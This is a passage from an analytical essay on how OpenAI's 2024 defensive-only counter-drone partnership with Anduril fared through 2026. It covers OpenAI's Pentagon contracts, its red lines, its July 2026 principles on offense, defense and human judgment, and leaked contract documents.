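Altman said in the announcement that OpenAI builds AI "to benefit as many people as possible". The charter's standard is higher, because it refers to all of humanity. It is probably too strict to read this as ruling out all military work on the grounds that a military protects some people against others. The charter's promise is about artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI did not claim to have in 2024, and few useful products benefit literally everyone.

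The direct effects of counter-drone work compare well with those of other military uses of AI. An interceptor can save lives by stopping an attack drone, which has no crew to kill. The indirect effects are harder to judge. Critics of missile defense have long argued that a better-protected government may be more willing to use force because it has less to fear from retaliation. Brose's argument about deterrence implies fewer wars instead, if potential attackers expect to fail. Which effect is larger depends on which government has the defenses and what else it plans to do, and a company that supplies only one component has little influence over either.

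OpenAI's help could also strengthen the rest of Anduril's business. Gizmodo's *OpenAI continues its mission of ethical AI*, a sarcastic article about the deal, conceded that most of Anduril's products are defensive but noted that the company also sells the Bolt-M, a drone that attacks by crashing into its target. Better counter-drone systems would bring Anduril money and customers even if OpenAI's models were never used in the Bolt-M.

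The companies also want to give the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies the most advanced AI available. That wider aim is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's mission than the drone work, because those agencies also carry out surveillance and offensive operations, and OpenAI's charter commits it to avoid helping anyone concentrate power unduly.

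## What became of the partnership and its limits, 2025 to December 2026

Very little public information about the partnership has appeared since its announcement. As of 5 December 2026, a search of both companies' publications, the defense press and interviews with Anduril's leaders found no report of a tested or fielded counter-drone product that uses OpenAI's models. The search was not exhaustive, and militaries keep many trials private, so the companies may well have built something that nobody has written about.

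The silence is still surprising, because Anduril's counter-drone business grew quickly in these two years. DefenseScoop's *Army picks Anduril to provide next-gen fire control platform for IBCS-M program* (2025) reported that the Army chose Lattice in November 2025 as its next fire-control platform, the software that matches weapons to targets. *Inside Anduril* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported that by May 2026 Lattice was on course to become the backbone of nearly every major US counter-drone program. The Army had also signed an expanded deal with Anduril worth up to $20 billion over ten years, and the company's air defenses were in the field during the war with Iran. Garfinkle's long profile of Schimpf has a good deal on Lattice and counter-drone systems but never mentions the OpenAI partnership. Neither does Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026),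 an article about whether AI suppliers may restrict military use, where the partnership would have been an obvious example.

In 2026, Anduril demonstrated its Battle Manager, air-defense software for Guam, during the exercise Valiant Shield. The software shows commanders which weapons are ready and how many interceptors remain, and recommends engagements, according to Defence Connect's *Anduril demonstrates AI-powered Battle Manager during Valiant Shield 2026*. Anduril said in 2024 that its Mesh software made no recommendations. But the article credits Lattice and names no language model. Anduril's description in ASDNews (2026) refers to "mission-realistic models", which are simulations for testing the system. Conventional optimization software can work out which interceptor should meet which threat, so there is no reason to assume that OpenAI's models are involved.

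OpenAI has said just as little about the partnership. When OpenAI (2025) brought its government work together under one name that June, it listed the national laboratories, NASA, the Air Force Research Laboratory and others, but not Anduril. The omission is weak evidence that the project had ended, because the list was of government bodies and Anduril is a company. The most likely explanation for the silence is that the work stayed small or experimental. Companies usually advertise a success of this kind, and OpenAI and Anduril had only committed to exploring uses.

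With no product to examine, the best evidence of what happened to the defensive-only limit comes from OpenAI's other military work.

### The June 2025 contract and the drone-swarm contest

In June 2025 OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million of that amount at the start, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025).

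The Pentagon and OpenAI described their $200 million contract differently. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025) reported that the Pentagon wanted prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI wrote about administrative work, such as health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defense. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that every use had to follow the company's usage policies, which still prohibited developing or using weapons. OpenAI did not extend the defensive-only limit to this contract. It broke no promise, because it had given that assurance only for the Anduril project, but the limit was evidently not a general rule for its military work.

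The drone-swarm contest brought OpenAI closer to combat. In January 2026 two Pentagon organizations offered $100 million for software that would let a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. The contest was to run for six months in five phases, with the later phases including finding and attacking targets, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI worked with two of the contestants, and The Decoder names one of them as Applied Intuition, which develops software for autonomous vehicles. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate voice commands into digital instructions and would not be used for operating the swarm, weapons integration or targeting.

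The 2024 restriction limited the whole system to defensive purposes, whereas in the contest OpenAI limited what its model did inside a system that might well be used to attack. Several defense officials told Bloomberg that they wanted to restrict generative AI to translation. But a mistranslation can also do harm. If a commander orders a search north of a road and the model writes "south", the swarm goes to the wrong place, even if other software picks every target.

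### The classified-network agreement

In February 2026 OpenAI also agreed to offer ChatGPT through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. Semafor reported that OpenAI accepted the clause allowing "all lawful uses" but supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its ordinary refusals. Some employees favored the deal because they didn't want to leave the work to xAI's Grok.

A bigger agreement covering the Pentagon's classified networks followed on 27 February. The Pentagon had just fallen out with Anthropic, which wanted guarantees that the military would not use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had historically reserved for foreign adversaries.

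OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, not on edge devices, with its own safety filters and with security-cleared staff involved.

The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than the red lines. It allows the models to be used for "all lawful purposes" and bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

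OpenAI relied on restricting its models to the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on local hardware. This is true of a weapon that has to keep working after it loses its radio link. With a good connection, though, a model in a data center could in principle choose a target and send the coordinates to a weapon. The restriction is still useful, mainly because it lets OpenAI monitor how the military uses the model.

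None of this shows where the Anduril work runs. WIRED's sources said the Anduril partnership covered only unclassified work. The February agreement is a separate contract, directly with the Pentagon, for classified networks, and the Anduril contract doesn't necessarily include its ban on edge devices. If it does, OpenAI's models can't run on a sensor tower or an interceptor, and a base could use them only while it had a connection.

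Luckey also objected on practical grounds to suppliers setting their own terms. He told Axios that it would produce "a patchwork of different regulations", because the Pentagon would have to check each operation against every company's rules. The defensive-only limit raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since someone would have to track which Lattice functions may use OpenAI's model.

The dispute also reached OpenAI's staff. About 70 employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", an open letter in solidarity with Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware. They were a small minority of the staff, and OpenAI's own Pentagon deal was still taking shape when they signed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the Pentagon agreement, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy had deserved more deliberation. The protest was more public than the internal discussion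 of the Anduril deal in December 2024. Critics had asked then whether a defensive project would stay defensive, but by 2026 the argument was about autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. OpenAI and the Pentagon added contract language on surveillance on 2 March but announced no change to the language on weapons.

### The principles of July 2026

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its work with armies, intelligence agencies and police. David Kris, a former head of the US Justice Department's national security division, helped run the process, which included listening sessions with staff. The principles apply to "current and future" partnerships, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). OpenAI did not mention Anduril, but the principles presumably cover the two companies' military air defense project if it is still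 active.

The principles depart most clearly from the December 2024 assurance on offensive operations. OpenAI rejects "a categorical distinction between offense and defense" as the place to draw the line, and it doesn't categorically exclude offensive military operations. Uses related to targeting are also "not categorically disallowed", but they get closer scrutiny if the system automates a substantial part of the targeting process or if its output bears directly on a decision to use force.

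Under the defensive-only limit, OpenAI would have had to refuse a request to help Anduril's Bolt-M find targets, because the Bolt-M is an attack weapon. Under the principles, OpenAI could accept or refuse after considering how much of the targeting the model does, how close that is to the use of force, and whether people can manage the system effectively.

OpenAI's main reason is that the same capability can be offensive or defensive depending on its purpose, context and intended effects. There is a lot of truth in this, since an air-defense system that protects an airfield also protects the bombers taking off from it. But some cases are clear. Almost anyone would call shooting down a drone on its way to a barracks defense, and nineteen months earlier OpenAI had found the distinction clear enough to use it to reassure its employees.

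OpenAI also argued more broadly that elected governments, rather than a small group of private actors, should decide how to use force, as long as they remain accountable and act within the law. It repeated its leaders' 2024 argument that democracies need powerful AI because their adversaries will have it. It called the principles an "evolution" in its approach, driven by changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and global threats. The argument from accountability is the strongest of these, but it depends on effective oversight. OpenAI concedes that AI can concentrate state power and create risks that existing oversight doesn't fully anticipate. It proposes to help regulators, courts and lawmakers understand the technology, but that will take time, and the military can use the models now.

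OpenAI has replaced the line between offense and defense with a requirement for "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force. People must make informed decisions about the conditions in which a system operates, including the type of target, area, duration and other constraints, but OpenAI does not require "a human decision on every discrete system action". Their judgment must also be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". OpenAI says it can become a formality if reviewers defer to the machine, have too little time to assess its output, or cannot understand it and step in.

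OpenAI wrote that its February red lines are consistent with the principles. That claim is easier to defend for the contract than for the red line on weapons, which ruled out, without exception, using the technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The principles allow a system that finds, selects and attacks targets by itself if people have authorized it and set its limits. Most people would call that an autonomous weapon, and it fits the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The red line may still hold as a stricter term of one agreement, but then it doesn't apply to OpenAI's other contracts, including the one with Anduril, unless they contain it too.

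The principles omit some earlier safeguards. They don't ban developing or using weapons, and OpenAI does not explain how they fit with the ban in its usage policies. They don't require cloud deployment, and they allow for sensitive settings where OpenAI's "visibility may appropriately be limited". The company plans to build up precedents by applying the principles to actual proposals. It will share these internally, subject to legal and security obligations, but does not promise to share them with the public. Outsiders will have much more trouble finding out what OpenAI has accepted as "appropriate" than they would have had seeing that an attack drone was not defensive.

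The principles respond to one objection from December 2024, that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. OpenAI acknowledges that some important US partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It says strategic alignment may count in their favor but should not settle the matter alone, and that it will also consider human rights, oversight and the risks of the particular use. That would give OpenAI grounds to object if Anduril wanted to sell an OpenAI-based counter-drone system to a monarchy such as Kuwait, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI has a contractual right to block the sale.

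The defensive-only limit on the Anduril work may still apply, since a contract can be narrower than the principles, which define the most that OpenAI will support. But OpenAI no longer has a general policy requiring the limit, and the two companies could presumably agree to drop it without announcing the change.

### An interceptor that needs one click

At Anduril's test site in 2024, one click would have ordered an attack drone to strike. Whether such a click amounts to appropriate human judgment depends on what the operator knows and how much time they have. It probably does when there is one hostile drone, a clear camera image and half a minute to decide, because the operator can look at the evidence and decline to strike if they notice a mistake.

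If 40 drones instead reach a base over two minutes and the operator has to click for each one, that leaves three seconds per drone. The operator still authorizes every strike, but this arrangement should fail under the principles because the operator has too little time to assess what the software presents, which is the problem OpenAI warns about.

The operator could also click once to put the whole system into an automatic mode. For the next 15 minutes, it would attack any small unmanned aircraft within 3 km of the base that wasn't broadcasting a friendly signal, without asking again. The principles could allow this, because a person has chosen the type of target, the area, the duration and the constraints. The Phalanx gun on US warships has had a similar mode since the 1980s, which lets it detect and fire at incoming missiles automatically.

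Fewer clicks can mean better judgment if the operator sets the limits calmly and in advance. How much protection the limits give depends on the air traffic and the software's error rate. Suppose that 20 friendly aircraft cross the area every hour and that the software has a 1% chance of mistaking each one for a hostile drone, independently of the others. If the automatic mode runs for an hour, the chance of attacking at least one friendly aircraft is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. In 15 minutes only five aircraft would cross, and the chance falls to about 5%. The shorter time limit removes almost three-quarters of the risk, but the remaining risk would be unacceptable near an airport. The operator would need to know the error rate to make an informed decision, and neither OpenAI nor Anduril has published one.

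Anduril has a commercial reason to favor automatic modes. In its statement on the Army's fire-control program, published in Soldier Systems' *Anduril Selected for US Army's Integrated Battle Command System Maneuver Program*, the company warned of swarms "striking before human decision loops close". If that is right, operators will often be unable to approve each engagement individually, and people will have to make the most important decisions before the attack starts.

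A language model that only wrote summaries would not fire anything in any of these cases, but its output would arguably bear directly on the use of force if the model labeled something "probably hostile" for a person with three seconds to decide whether to fire. Bearing directly on the use of force is OpenAI's own threshold for closer scrutiny.

### The contract documents of September 2026

In September 2026 The Intercept published documents from a lawsuit over the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in 2025 to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". That wording supports the Pentagon's broad description of OpenAI's contract more than it supports OpenAI's emphasis on paperwork and health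 care.

Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that one document, an updated version of OpenAI's contract, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft, that OpenAI had rejected the language and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also denies that the companies' final agreement included the clause. But The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then hours later told the outlet to disregard that confirmation. The documents therefore show that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused, but not that OpenAI agreed to supply one.
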